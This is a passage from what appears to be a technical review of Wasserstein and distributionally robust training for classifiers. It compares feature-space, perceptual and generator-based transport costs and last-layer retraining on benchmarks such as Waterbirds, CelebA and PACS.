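RandAugment beats the feature-space methods on every benchmark where the table compares them. The digit scores for the three feature-space methods match figures published in 2020 by Qiao et al. and Zhao et al., so they probably do not come from a new side-by-side test.

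Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, report more mixed results. On digits, RandAugment reached 71.8% accuracy, far above the original feature-space method (54.6%) and M-ADA (59.5%). On PACS, with an older network, it reached 49.5%, slightly below the original method (50.9%) and M-ADA (51.0%). Cho and Chunara suggest that learning from one random edit can make the network forget what it learned from another. When they repeatedly averaged the network's weights with those of an earlier copy, RandAugment's accuracy on PACS rose to 58.4%.

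They also point out that adversarial methods need extra passes through the network to create each altered image, whereas random edits add almost no computation. The original digit experiments used 15 ascent steps for each altered image.

The advantage of the entropy term is also less certain in newer tests. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) reports 61.1% on PACS for the original method and 60.2% for the version with entropy. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, the version with entropy scores higher, at 45.4% against 44.8%. The original method's PACS scores range from 37.8% to 61.1% across these three papers, so comparisons between papers mean little.

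AdvST suggests that an adversary can still be useful if it has better changes to choose from. Heidari and colleagues explain that it treats standard image edits as adjustable transformations and searches for settings that are difficult for the network. Because the adversary can only rotate, recolour or distort an image in specified ways, it cannot simply add faint noise. On PACS, AdvST scored 64.1%, almost 20 points above RandAugment.

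BiSDG, Heidari and colleagues' own method, groups standard edits into five artificial domains and trains the network to adjust to each. It also includes an adversarial term with an ℓ2 limit on pixel changes. Removing that term lowered digit accuracy from 82.7% to 79.2%, so small adversarial changes can still improve accuracy when combined with a good set of edits.

However, these edits contain outside knowledge. People chose edits they expected to preserve the label, and some closely match the test domains. For instance, BiSDG's list includes colour shifts and inversion, which can turn a white digit on black into a dark digit on a light or coloured background. A feature-space cost is supposed to work without such a list. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that neither adversarial augmentation nor related methods that alter style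 can cover an arbitrary style far from the training domain.

### Pretrained encoders

Most of these experiments use small networks or networks trained on ImageNet, but much of the newer work on unfamiliar domains starts from CLIP, the image-and-caption model from the Waterbirds tests. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey, describes a shift towards adjusting CLIP's text prompts and using its learned connection between images and language. Adjusting the prompts usually brings modest but stable gains over using CLIP without further training.

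CLIP's advantage depends heavily on its training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the domains in the training data and found that diversity was critical for generalizing to new ones. It also cites earlier work in which CLIP's performance fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models when its training data lacked this diversity. A model already trained on many sketches and cartoons does not need adversarial training to generate examples of those styles.

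This also makes CLIP's scores harder to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) questions whether the usual benchmarks are difficult enough, since CLIP's pretraining data may have included images from the supposedly new domains. A high score on PACS sketches may then reflect familiarity with sketches rather than an ability to handle new styles.

A pretrained encoder could still supply the transport cost. This would address the objection that early features are uninformative, and freezing the encoder would keep the cost from changing during training. There is little direct evidence on whether training with this cost would improve on CLIP alone. The encoder would also have to be insensitive to shortcuts, because otherwise changes to them would have a high transport cost.

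### Transport costs for text

Pixel norms have no direct equivalent for text, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *TPO* (2026) uses a feature-space cost to train language models on human preferences. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The adversary may change the prompt's embedding, a vector that represents its content. The cost is half the squared distance between the original and changed embeddings. Changing either response has an infinite cost.

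This is the same construction as for images, with the responses in place of the label. However, the adversary can add any vector to the embedding, so the result may not represent any possible prompt. An infinite cost for changing the responses also assumes that the preferred response remains better after the prompt moves. This may not hold if the embedding moves from a request for a short summary towards a request for a detailed one.

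Other work on language models uses Wasserstein balls without a cost between texts. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025), the adversary changes only one number for each pair of responses, the strength of the preference for one over the other. The ball therefore covers errors in preference strength but not new prompts or responses.

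## Whether a feature-space cost can break a shortcut

A feature-space cost can reduce reliance on a shortcut only if the encoder's features change little when the shortcut changes and a lot when the core feature changes. Features from an encoder trained on data that contain the shortcut may do the opposite. Few published experiments test Wasserstein training with a feature-space cost on shortcut benchmarks. In the most direct one, this training did much worse than a version that also used group labels.

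### The circularity objection

Suppose a network has learned to recognize waterbirds mainly by the water. Its features may then differ more between two backgrounds than between two birds. If they do, a transport cost computed from those features is high for changing the background and low for changing the bird, so the adversary mostly changes the bird. The cost therefore reflects the same reliance on the background that robust training is supposed to correct.

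The earlier two-feature example shows how much damage this can do. The numbers are an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a frozen encoder multiplies the core feature by 0.1 and the shortcut by 2. The squared distance between its outputs is then

c = (0.1δ_1)² + (2δ_2)² = 0.01δ_1² + 4δ_2²

The transport-cost coefficients are therefore a₁ = 0.01 for the core feature and a₂ = 4 for the shortcut. For a linear classifier with weights w = (1, 2), the penalty terms w_i²/a_i are 100 for the core feature and 1 for the shortcut, so training mainly penalizes the core feature. Swapping the two scales changes the terms to 0.25 and 400, so training mainly penalizes the shortcut.

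| Encoder scales (core, shortcut) | Prices | Penalty terms for w = (1, 2) | Moves when ρ = 1 | Lowest-penalty weights with mean margin 5 | Their mean margin if the shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 2) | (0.01, 4) | 100 and 1 | (9.95, 0.05) | (0.003, 2.50) | −4.99 |
| (2, 0.1) | (4, 0.01) | 0.25 and 400 | (0.01, 10.00) | (4.95, 0.02) | 4.90 |

In the first row, the adversary moves the core feature by almost ten times its average value and barely changes the shortcut. The resulting model does worse than one trained with equal transport costs, which had a mean margin of −3.00 after the reversal.

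There is some evidence that real features behave like the first row. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports that images with the same spurious attribute lie close together in a network's feature space, and its method uses this closeness to find groups of images that share a shortcut.

### When the encoder is part of the trained model

In the example, the encoder only supplies the cost. In the method of Volpi and colleagues, it is also part of the model being trained, and the calculation changes. Let s_i be the encoder's scale for feature i and v_i the weight that the last layer gives it, so that w_i = s_i v_i. The price of feature i is s_i², and

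w_i²/a_i = (s_i v_i)²/s_i² = v_i²

The scales cancel, which gives the earlier result that the penalty is √ρ times the length of v. With scales of 0.1 and 2, v must be (10, 1) to produce w = (1, 2), so the terms are still 100 and 1. But training can now raise the core feature's scale to 1 and lower its last-layer weight to 1, which reduces its term from 100 to 1 without changing the predictions. Training can rescale either feature this way, so the penalty alone gives neither feature an advantage.

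In practice, other regularization limits how large the features can grow. Suppose s_1² + s_2² is fixed. With the best choice of scales, the penalty is then proportional to |w_1| + |w_2|, which also treats the two features alike. When the model has to fit the training data, however, the penalty favours the feature with the stronger signal. In the two-feature example, a mean margin of 5 requires a weight of 5 on the core feature alone or 2.5 on the shortcut alone. The penalty is lower for the shortcut, so the model uses only that feature.

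### Free exchanges and a moving ball

An encoder may also give two different images the same features, so that replacing one with the other has zero transport cost. If the classifier uses the same encoder, it gives both images the same prediction, and the replacement has no effect. Training therefore cannot make the classifier use a detail that the encoder has dropped.

If a separate encoder supplies the cost, the network being trained may be able to tell apart images that the encoder cannot. An encoder that ignores backgrounds would let the adversary replace them freely, which is what we want for Waterbirds. An encoder that ignores bills would let the adversary give a waterbird a landbird's bill and keep the label "waterbird", so the network would have to learn to ignore bills.

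The cost changes as the encoder trains, so the ball changes too. If all the features double in size, every squared distance quadruples, and a distribution near the edge of the ball ends up outside it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) train the encoder together with the classifier, but their convergence proof holds only if the features stay fixed, which they describe as an idealized case.

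### Last-layer retraining

The circularity objection assumes that a network's reliance on the shortcut shows up in the distances between its features, but the reliance could come from the last layer instead. Feature scales of (0.1, 2) with last-layer weights of (1, 1) give the same predictions as feature scales of (1, 1) with last-layer weights of (0.1, 2). The feature-space cost penalizes changes to the shortcut more than changes to the other feature in the first case, and penalizes both equally in the second.

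In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) investigated what the features of ordinary networks contain. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images. They then tested each network on ordinary test images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

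| Match between bird and background in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds could recognize the birds once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's class scores for an image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two-feature linear model is therefore a reasonable description of how these networks combine bird and background.

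Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the features and replaces the last layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer.
3. Take a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group, and fit a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty to their features.

They repeated the third step ten times with different balanced samples and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to detect blond hair and gender is the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues report that only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both datasets.

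An ℓ1 penalty corresponds to an unsquared ℓ∞ transport cost. Each fit in the third step is therefore equivalent to Wasserstein robust training of the last layer with a feature-space cost, if labels are fixed and the adversary can choose any feature vector. The ℓ∞ cost does not distinguish features that describe the background from other features. Unlike in the circular case, however, the ball is centred on data in which the background no longer predicts the label.

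Later papers largely agree that the fault is in the last layer. *Elastic Representation* (2025) attributes low accuracy on minority groups to a last layer that gives spurious features too much weight. *HSFM* (2026) freezes the encoder for the same reason, and improves robustness by optimizing in feature space and adapting the last layer.

But the core feature cannot always be recovered. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as a simple shortcut and a harder core feature in the bottom half. When the shortcut always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer recovered the core feature well if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time, a new last layer recovered all three kinds of core feature.

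Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that using features from every layer significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A transport cost measured only at the last hidden layer would also miss those attributes. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) concluded from medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that last-layer retraining could help the worst group but left networks susceptible to spurious correlations.

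Reweighting existing features can also have a smaller effect than retraining the whole network. To make a ResNet-50 rely more on shape, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on ImageNet images with replaced textures. This raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

These results weaken the circularity objection, because they show that a network can rely on a shortcut and still have good features for the bird. But distances between those features may still give the bird too little weight. To find out, we would need to compare how far the features move when the background changes with how far they move when the bird changes. Waterbirds suits this test well, since its images are birds pasted onto backgrounds.

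Group labels can supply the missing weights, as environments do in the method of Liu and colleagues. For example, the cost could penalize any change in the score from a retrained last layer, just as knowledge-guided training uses the coefficients of an earlier model. But the retrained layer already gives us a classifier that relies much less on the background, so robust training is worthwhile only if it improves on that classifier.

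### Encoders pretrained on broad data

If the features come from a separately trained, frozen encoder, the cost does not depend on the network being trained. The features of an encoder trained on images of birds in many places may also separate birds from backgrounds better than those of a network trained only on Waterbirds.

Broad pretraining doesn't guarantee this. CLIP and SigLIP 2, for example, had a worst-group accuracy of about 51% in the Waterbirds tests described earlier. Those tests show that broad data had not removed the link between bird and background, though they did not measure distances between images.

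Results on fixed features also vary widely. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) refits only the last layer on Waterbirds and CelebA. Across its settings, worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with ordinary training, while the averages for the robust methods ranged from 63% to 95%. The paper excludes 33 of its 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy was below a set minimum, so the full range may be wider.

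The best feature-space cost may come from an encoder adjusted for the purpose, such as the version of CLIP that Zaazou and Thomas retrained to ignore backgrounds. Distances between its features should be small when only the background changes. However, a classifier on top of that encoder already reached 91.8% without robust training, so a cost based on the encoder would be most useful for training a different network, perhaps a smaller one, that has to learn its own features.

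### Tests with a Wasserstein ball in feature space

Jo and colleagues tested ordinary Wasserstein robust training with a feature-space cost on Waterbirds and CelebA. The cost is the Euclidean distance between the outputs of the last hidden layer, or infinite if the label changes. They use an infinite-order ball, so the limit on transport cost applies to each image separately.

They ran this test on modified datasets in which the smallest group changes between training and testing. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wear glasses only in the test images. At every radius, training with the ordinary Wasserstein ball gave much lower worst-group accuracy than their own method, which reached 93.7% on Waterbirds and 72.1% on CelebA. They present the ball's results as curves and do not compare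 them with ordinary training in their discussion, which leaves open whether the ball helped at all.

Their own method combines the ball with the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Each group has its own ball, with a radius proportional to 1/√(group size). In the original Waterbirds data, the 56 waterbirds on land get a radius about eight times that of the 3,498 landbirds on land.

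Jo and colleagues give two reasons why the ordinary ball does worse. It uses the same radius for every group, although small groups represent their true distributions less reliably. It also doesn't correct for group proportions. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the original training set, so even a large loss on them has little effect on the average loss.

The table separates the effect of the group weights from that of the ball. It gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first on the original dataset and then on the modified one. Coloured MNIST has red and green digits, with colour as the shortcut. Its modified version rotates the smallest group by 90 degrees at test time.

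| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6 / not reported | 47.7 / not reported | 3.4 / not reported |
| Last-layer retraining, using training images only | 90.2 / 89.2 | 80.7 / 50.3 | 59.8 / 28.0 |
| Worst-group training | 90.6 / 91.7 | 89.3 / 59.8 | 73.1 / 65.9 |
| Worst-group training with a ball for each group | 90.8 / 93.7 | 90.4 / 72.1 | 73.6 / 71.8 |

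On the original datasets, nearly all the improvement over ordinary training comes from the group weights. Adding the balls raises accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points, about as much as the results vary between runs. The gains are larger on the modified datasets, up to 12.3 points on CelebA, but those datasets add changes within a group, such as new species or glasses. The balls seem to help mainly with these changes, while the group weights counter the shortcut.

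Scores on the modified Waterbirds are higher because Jo and colleagues corrected an error in the original dataset, which labels three landbird species as waterbirds. With correct labels and no change of species, worst-group training scored 94.1% and their method 95.1%.

*Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes* also combines group weights with a Wasserstein ball for each group, but learns the sizes of its sets during training.

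### Using unlabelled images from the missing group

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group labels with unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used. For Waterbirds, the labelled training data contain three of the four groups, and the fourth, waterbirds on land, provides 56 unlabelled images.

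They first train a network on the labelled data and freeze its features. They then draw ten random samples from those data and fit a logistic regression to each. For every unlabelled image, a weighted mixture of the ten predictions serves as the label. The adversary can move the image's features within a small ball and shift the mixture towards the predictions that the current classifier fits worst. The table gives accuracy on the missing group in percent:

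| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, three groups | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| Worst-group training, three groups | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned without target labels | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned on a few labelled target images | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Worst-group training, all four groups with labels | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

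The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are large, but these scores are weaker evidence than ordinary worst-group accuracy. Every image in the missing group has the same label, so a classifier that always predicted "waterbird" would score 100% on Waterbirds. The final classifier also trains only on images from that group, which makes it more likely to favour one label. We would need its accuracy on the other three groups to rule this out.

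The results also combine the effects of the ball, the mixture and the unlabelled images. Kim and colleagues varied the ball's radius and the mixture's freedom separately in tests on ordinary digits. Moderate values of either generally improved accuracy, but those tests do not show what the ball contributes when there is a shortcut. On coloured MNIST, the full method still misclassifies more than 90% of the missing group.

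### Making label-correlated features cheap

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) uses random noise in feature space instead of an adversary. Its experiments are still informative because they compare treating all features equally with targeting the shortcut.

Their encoder compresses each image into a few coordinates and is trained so that different coordinates describe different properties. They measure the correlation v_i between each coordinate and the label, then add noise to coordinate i in proportion to v_i. The classifier has to predict the right label from the noisy coordinates and give similar outputs with and without the noise. For small amounts of noise, this penalizes the classifier's squared slope along coordinate i in proportion to v_i². A transport cost with coordinate weights proportional to 1/v_i² would have a similar effect.

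This is the reverse of the metric learning of Blanchet and colleagues, which assigns a high cost to changes that separate the classes. Pal and colleagues assume that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than core features do. Coloured MNIST is designed to meet this condition. A quarter of its labels are flipped at random, so a digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicts it 90%.

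When the test reversed the link between colour and label, noise targeted at the correlated coordinates raised accuracy close to the 75% limit, while equal noise on every coordinate did not improve it. Even when colour matched the label in every training image, the targeted method scored 70.3% on the reversed test, compared with 0% for ordinary training. When colour carried no information about the label, the targeted method scored 4 to 6 points below ordinary training.

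The method also depends on how the encoder separates the image's properties. With weaker pressure to separate them, colour spread over many coordinates and accuracy on the reversed test fell to about 10%. The method can also fail to help when the shortcut and the intended feature have similar correlations with the label. The earlier water and bill detectors are right 95% and 90% of the time, so with equally common classes their correlations with the label are 0.9 and 0.8. The penalty on water would then be only about 1.27 times the penalty on the bill. If the bill were the better predictor, it would get the larger penalty.

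When the Waterbirds training set had no mismatched images, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 31.0%, compared with 23.9% for ordinary training. Pal and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of separating the bird from a complex background when the encoder starts from pixels. With features from a pretrained ResNet-50 and the standard training set, which includes mismatched images, the method scored 87.3% and ordinary training 72.6%. Because the training set also changed, the pretrained features may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments. The paper describes the ResNet-50 as frozen in one passage and fine-tuned in another.

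*Chroma-VAE* (2022) instead tries to confine the shortcut to one part of the feature vector, then classifies images using the rest. Pal and colleagues found that its robustness largely disappeared when they replaced its nearest-neighbour classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network. The remaining features still contained the shortcut at a smaller scale, and these classifiers could offset the smaller scale by giving it a large weight.

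A Wasserstein penalty would discourage the last layer from amplifying a shortcut that the encoder has shrunk. In the swapped example at the start of the section, the encoder multiplies the shortcut by 0.1, so the last layer needs a weight of 20 to restore the shortcut's original weight of 2. That adds 400 to the sum in the penalty. The encoder must be frozen for this to work, because otherwise training could enlarge the shortcut inside the encoder and keep the last-layer weight small.

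## Perceptual, generative and manifold costs

A transport cost can also be defined from outside the classifier, using a model of human vision, a network that generates images, or the way the training examples lie relative to one another. These costs rule out much of the meaningless noise that pixel norms allow, but most of them still assign a high cost to changing a shortcut alone. Under a perceptual distance, changing the background has a high cost because the change is easy to see. Under a generator-based cost, it has a high cost if objects and backgrounds went together in the generator's training images. The method with the best results on shortcuts only moves probability between existing training examples, so it needs some examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong label.

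### Perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, train networks against changes that people can barely see. They measure visibility with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance computed in three steps:

1. Pass both images through a convolutional network and record the output of every layer.
2. At each position in each layer, rescale the list of channel values to length 1.
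3. Average the squared difference between the two images' lists over the positions in each layer, add up the layers, and take the square root.

The feature-space cost of Volpi and colleagues used only the last hidden layer. LPIPS also includes the early layers, which respond to colours and edges, so two images must look alike to be close in LPIPS distance.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the distance against human judgement by showing people an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asking whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Even with an untrained network, the distance matched people's answers better than ℓ2 did.

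In training, each image may move up to a fixed LPIPS distance ε. The adversary looks for the image that maximizes

loss − λ × max(0, LPIPS distance − ε)

so changes within the limit are free and larger ones carry a penalty. The distance can come from a separate AlexNet or from the network in training. In the second case the ball changes during training, as it does with other feature-space costs.

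Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the networks against attacks that perceptual training had not used: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise, slight spatial distortion, recolouring and, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, changes to the JPEG encoding. The table gives accuracy in percent. Under "all attacks", an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, all attacks | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, all attacks |
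|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 89.1 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ limit | 86.8 | 1.0 | 81.7 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 limit | 85.0 | 4.0 | 75.3 | 12.3 |
| Worst of the tested attacks | 84.0 | 21.4 | not reported | not reported |
| LPIPS from the network itself | 82.4 | 21.9 | 72.6 | 32.5 |
| LPIPS from AlexNet | 71.6 | 27.8 | 75.7 | 25.5 |

On CIFAR-10, perceptual training did at least as well as training on the test attacks themselves and took a quarter of the time. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, this is because attacks that are about equally visible have very different ℓ2 and ℓ∞ lengths but similar LPIPS lengths, so a single moderate LPIPS radius covers all of them.

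Perceptual training trades away some protection against any one attack. Under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the network trained with AlexNet's LPIPS had 28.7% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for the one trained with an ℓ∞ limit. Perceptual training is also far from solving the problem of perceptual attacks, since the strongest one left every network with less than 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and less than 3% on ImageNet-100.

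This ball excludes new backgrounds by design. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a visible patch can also fall outside their limit while leaving an image's class unchanged. A larger radius would not help much, because a ball large enough to include a new background would also include a new object. LPIPS averages over positions, so if the background fills three quarters of an image and every position changes by a similar amount, replacing the background moves the image about three times as far in squared distance as replacing the object. Squared ℓ2 distance gave the same ratio. The ball includes mild recolouring, so training over it might reduce a network's reliance on a faint tint.

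### Distance between a generator's codes

A generator turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. If the transport cost is the distance between codes, the adversary changes the image by changing its code. The adversary can then make only changes that the generator has learned to produce, which excludes most pixel noise.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used this idea to study the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space that contains realistic images. They found that ordinary pixel attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles. To keep attacks on the manifold, they trained a separate generator for each class and let the adversary change each coordinate of the generator's input code by at most 0.3. These attacks changed recognizable features of the images, for example by removing the tail of a handwritten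 8 or the collar of a pullover.

Training on these images improved accuracy on new test images, but the gain depended on the generator. On FONTS, a synthetic set of letters whose manifold Stutz and colleagues knew exactly, the gain was large, especially with few training images. It was smaller but still clear on handwritten characters, and it disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that the generators fitted less well. Training against an adversary that could only shift, shear, scale and rotate the images restored the gain on Fashion-MNIST.

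Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold errors are ordinary test errors, since the altered images could have come from the data distribution. That explains the better accuracy, but it also limits how much the method can reduce reliance on shortcuts. If the data distribution contains hardly any waterbirds on land, a network can be robust to on-manifold changes and still misclassify those birds.

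In *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) combine codes with an average budget. They use the squared distance between the codes of a pretrained variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder that can also generate new images. They store an altered code for each training image and move it one step each time the classifier updates, whereas Sinha and colleagues restart the search for every image. They also train another network to copy these moves, so it can alter images outside the training set.

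On MNIST, the test digits that changed most came to look more like another digit. The adversary had therefore altered the core feature without changing the label, which is the problem that an infinite label cost creates. The image results are mainly convergence curves and sample pictures, so they show that the search works in code space but give little evidence of how robust the classifier becomes. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) likewise treats the inner maximization as a way to construct informative worst-case samples.

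### How biased data tie the object to the background

A generator trained on biased photographs can assign a very high cost to exactly the images that robust training needs. A simple linear model shows how. Describe each photograph by two numbers: the bird is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background is +1 for water and −1 for land. The two classes are equally common. Training pushes the codes of a variational autoencoder towards a standard Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate has the same spread, so suppose the code consists of two coordinates:

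(bird + background) / its standard deviation, and (bird − background) / its standard deviation

When bird and background agree in 95% of photographs, the sum has a variance of 3.8 and the difference a variance of 0.2. Replacing the background alone changes both the sum and the difference by 2, which gives a squared distance of 4/3.8 + 4/0.2 ≈ 21.1. Replacing the bird and the background together changes only the sum, by 4, which gives a squared distance of 16/3.8 ≈ 4.2.

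| Photographs in which bird and background agree | Cost of replacing the background alone | Cost of replacing both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 95% | 21.1 | 4.2 |
| 99% | 101.0 | 4.0 |
| 100% | no code exists | 4.0 |

In unbiased data, replacing only the background costs half as much as replacing both the bird and the background. When bird type and background agree in 95% of images, it costs five times as much as replacing both. The adversary would then turn a waterbird on water into a landbird on land and keep the label "waterbird". Stutz and colleagues' method prevents that error by using a separate generator for each class. However, the waterbird generator is still trained mostly on images of birds on water, and in this model the cost of moving a waterbird to land remains 21.1.

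Replacing only the bird also has a transport cost of 21.1. A linear classifier therefore receives the same penalty whether it uses only the bird or only the background, and robust training favours neither.

This calculation is only a theoretical argument. A real generator is nonlinear and might give the bird and the background separate coordinates, which would let the adversary combine them freely. But the usual training objective does not require this, and if the bird and background always match in the training data, the data contain no evidence that they can vary separately.

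### Learning the changes from pairs

One way around the problem is to show the generator which changes should be possible. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images in which the second is an altered version of the first. An encoder compresses the difference between them into a code z, and a generator g(z, x) learns to rebuild the altered image from the original x and the code. For a new image x, the adversary may then choose any

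g(z, x) with the length of z at most ε.

Wong and Kolter say that such a set should contain a close match to every real alteration, which makes it suitable for worst-case training. It should also give real alterations a high probability, which makes it suitable for random sampling. They prove that a conditional variational autoencoder has both properties if its training loss is low enough.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of blur, weather effect and digital distortion at the highest severity. The table gives accuracy in percent. "New corruptions" are three kinds that the generator was not trained on. The last column gives accuracy under the worst change with ε = 10.2, the 75th percentile of the code lengths.

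| Training | Unaltered | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Worst samples from the generator | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |
| ℓ2 pixel limit | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 20.6 |

Training with the learned set clearly works better here than training with the pixel norm, although the pixel-trained network saw no examples of the corruptions. On ordinary corrupted images, training on random samples works just as well as training on adversarial ones. The adversary helps only in the last column, which uses the same learned set for training and testing.

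In a second experiment, the task was to label the materials in about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Training on the real photographs gave 45.2% accuracy under varied lighting, and adversarial training with the generator gave 41.7%. Under the worst lighting in the learned set, adversarial training did better, with 35.4% accuracy compared with 27.1% for training on the real photographs.

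This approach could assign a low cost to changing only a shortcut. A generator trained on pairs of images that show the same bird on two backgrounds would learn to replace backgrounds, and it can change different pixels in each image, unlike the matrix that Naumann and colleagues built from recorded displacements. But someone who can make these pairs can also train on them directly. Zaazou and Thomas did something close to this when they retrained CLIP on birds with random backgrounds. Wong and Kolter's results suggest that a generator could still add variety beyond the recorded pairs, but they tested corruptions and lighting, not backgrounds.

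### Diffusion models without a transport cost

Diffusion models generate data by removing noise in many small steps. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, use one as the adversary and drop the transport cost. The adversary may change the diffusion model's parameters in any way that keeps its training loss on the original data below a budget. It does this by maximizing

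average task loss on generated examples − μ × diffusion training loss

where μ rises whenever the training loss exceeds the budget and falls otherwise. The predictor then trains on samples from the altered diffusion model. A follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026), extends the method to other generators and compares it with DRAGEN, an earlier method that places a Wasserstein ball in a generator's code space.

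In the main experiment, Wen and Yang forecast carbon emissions from electricity data. They trained on data from California in 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 datasets from other years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom.

| Training | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0450 |
| Wasserstein ball on the raw data | 0.0342 |
| Extra diffusion samples, no adversary | 0.0271 |
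| DRAGEN | 0.0230 |
| Diffusion adversary | 0.0163 |

Measuring the cost between codes instead of raw data lowered the error by about a third, and the diffusion adversary lowered it further. Adding diffusion samples without the adversary produced more than 60% of the total improvement. These shifts between regions and years also differ from shifts that break a shortcut.

The budget only loosely constrains examples that break a shortcut. The diffusion training loss limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the training distribution to the generated one, apart from terms that the adversary cannot change. If 80% of the generated examples follow the training distribution and the other 20% are of a kind it never contains, the divergence is −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22, whatever those new examples look like. Waterbirds on land would give the same divergence as images of static, so only what the diffusion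 model has learned keeps the new examples realistic.

Wen and Yang also bound the error that arises when the generator cannot produce some of the data the model will be tested on. Let Γ be the largest Wasserstein distance from any possible test distribution to the nearest distribution the generator can produce. The adversary can underestimate the true worst-case loss by an extra amount of up to Γ times the steepest slope of the loss. If half of the test photographs show a combination the generator cannot draw, Γ is at least half the distance from those photographs to the nearest ones it can draw.

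### Moving probability along a graph of the data

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, avoid generated examples. They argue that standard Wasserstein training moves examples in straight lines, which soon leave the data manifold. The midpoint between two bird photographs in pixel space, for instance, is a double exposure. Such images tend to have a high loss, so they use up the transport budget, and training focuses on them instead of the real task.

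Their alternative has three parts:

1. Link each training example to its k nearest neighbours, which gives a graph that follows the shape of the data.
2. Let probability flow along the links from examples with a lower loss to examples with a higher loss. The rate is proportional to the difference in loss and to the probability at the starting point.
3. Stop after a fixed number of steps, which takes the place of a radius, and update the model on the reweighted examples.

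The transport cost is the least effort needed to move the probability along the links, so moving probability to a distant example has a high transport cost even if that example's loss is high. A small extra term keeps the weights from becoming too uneven.

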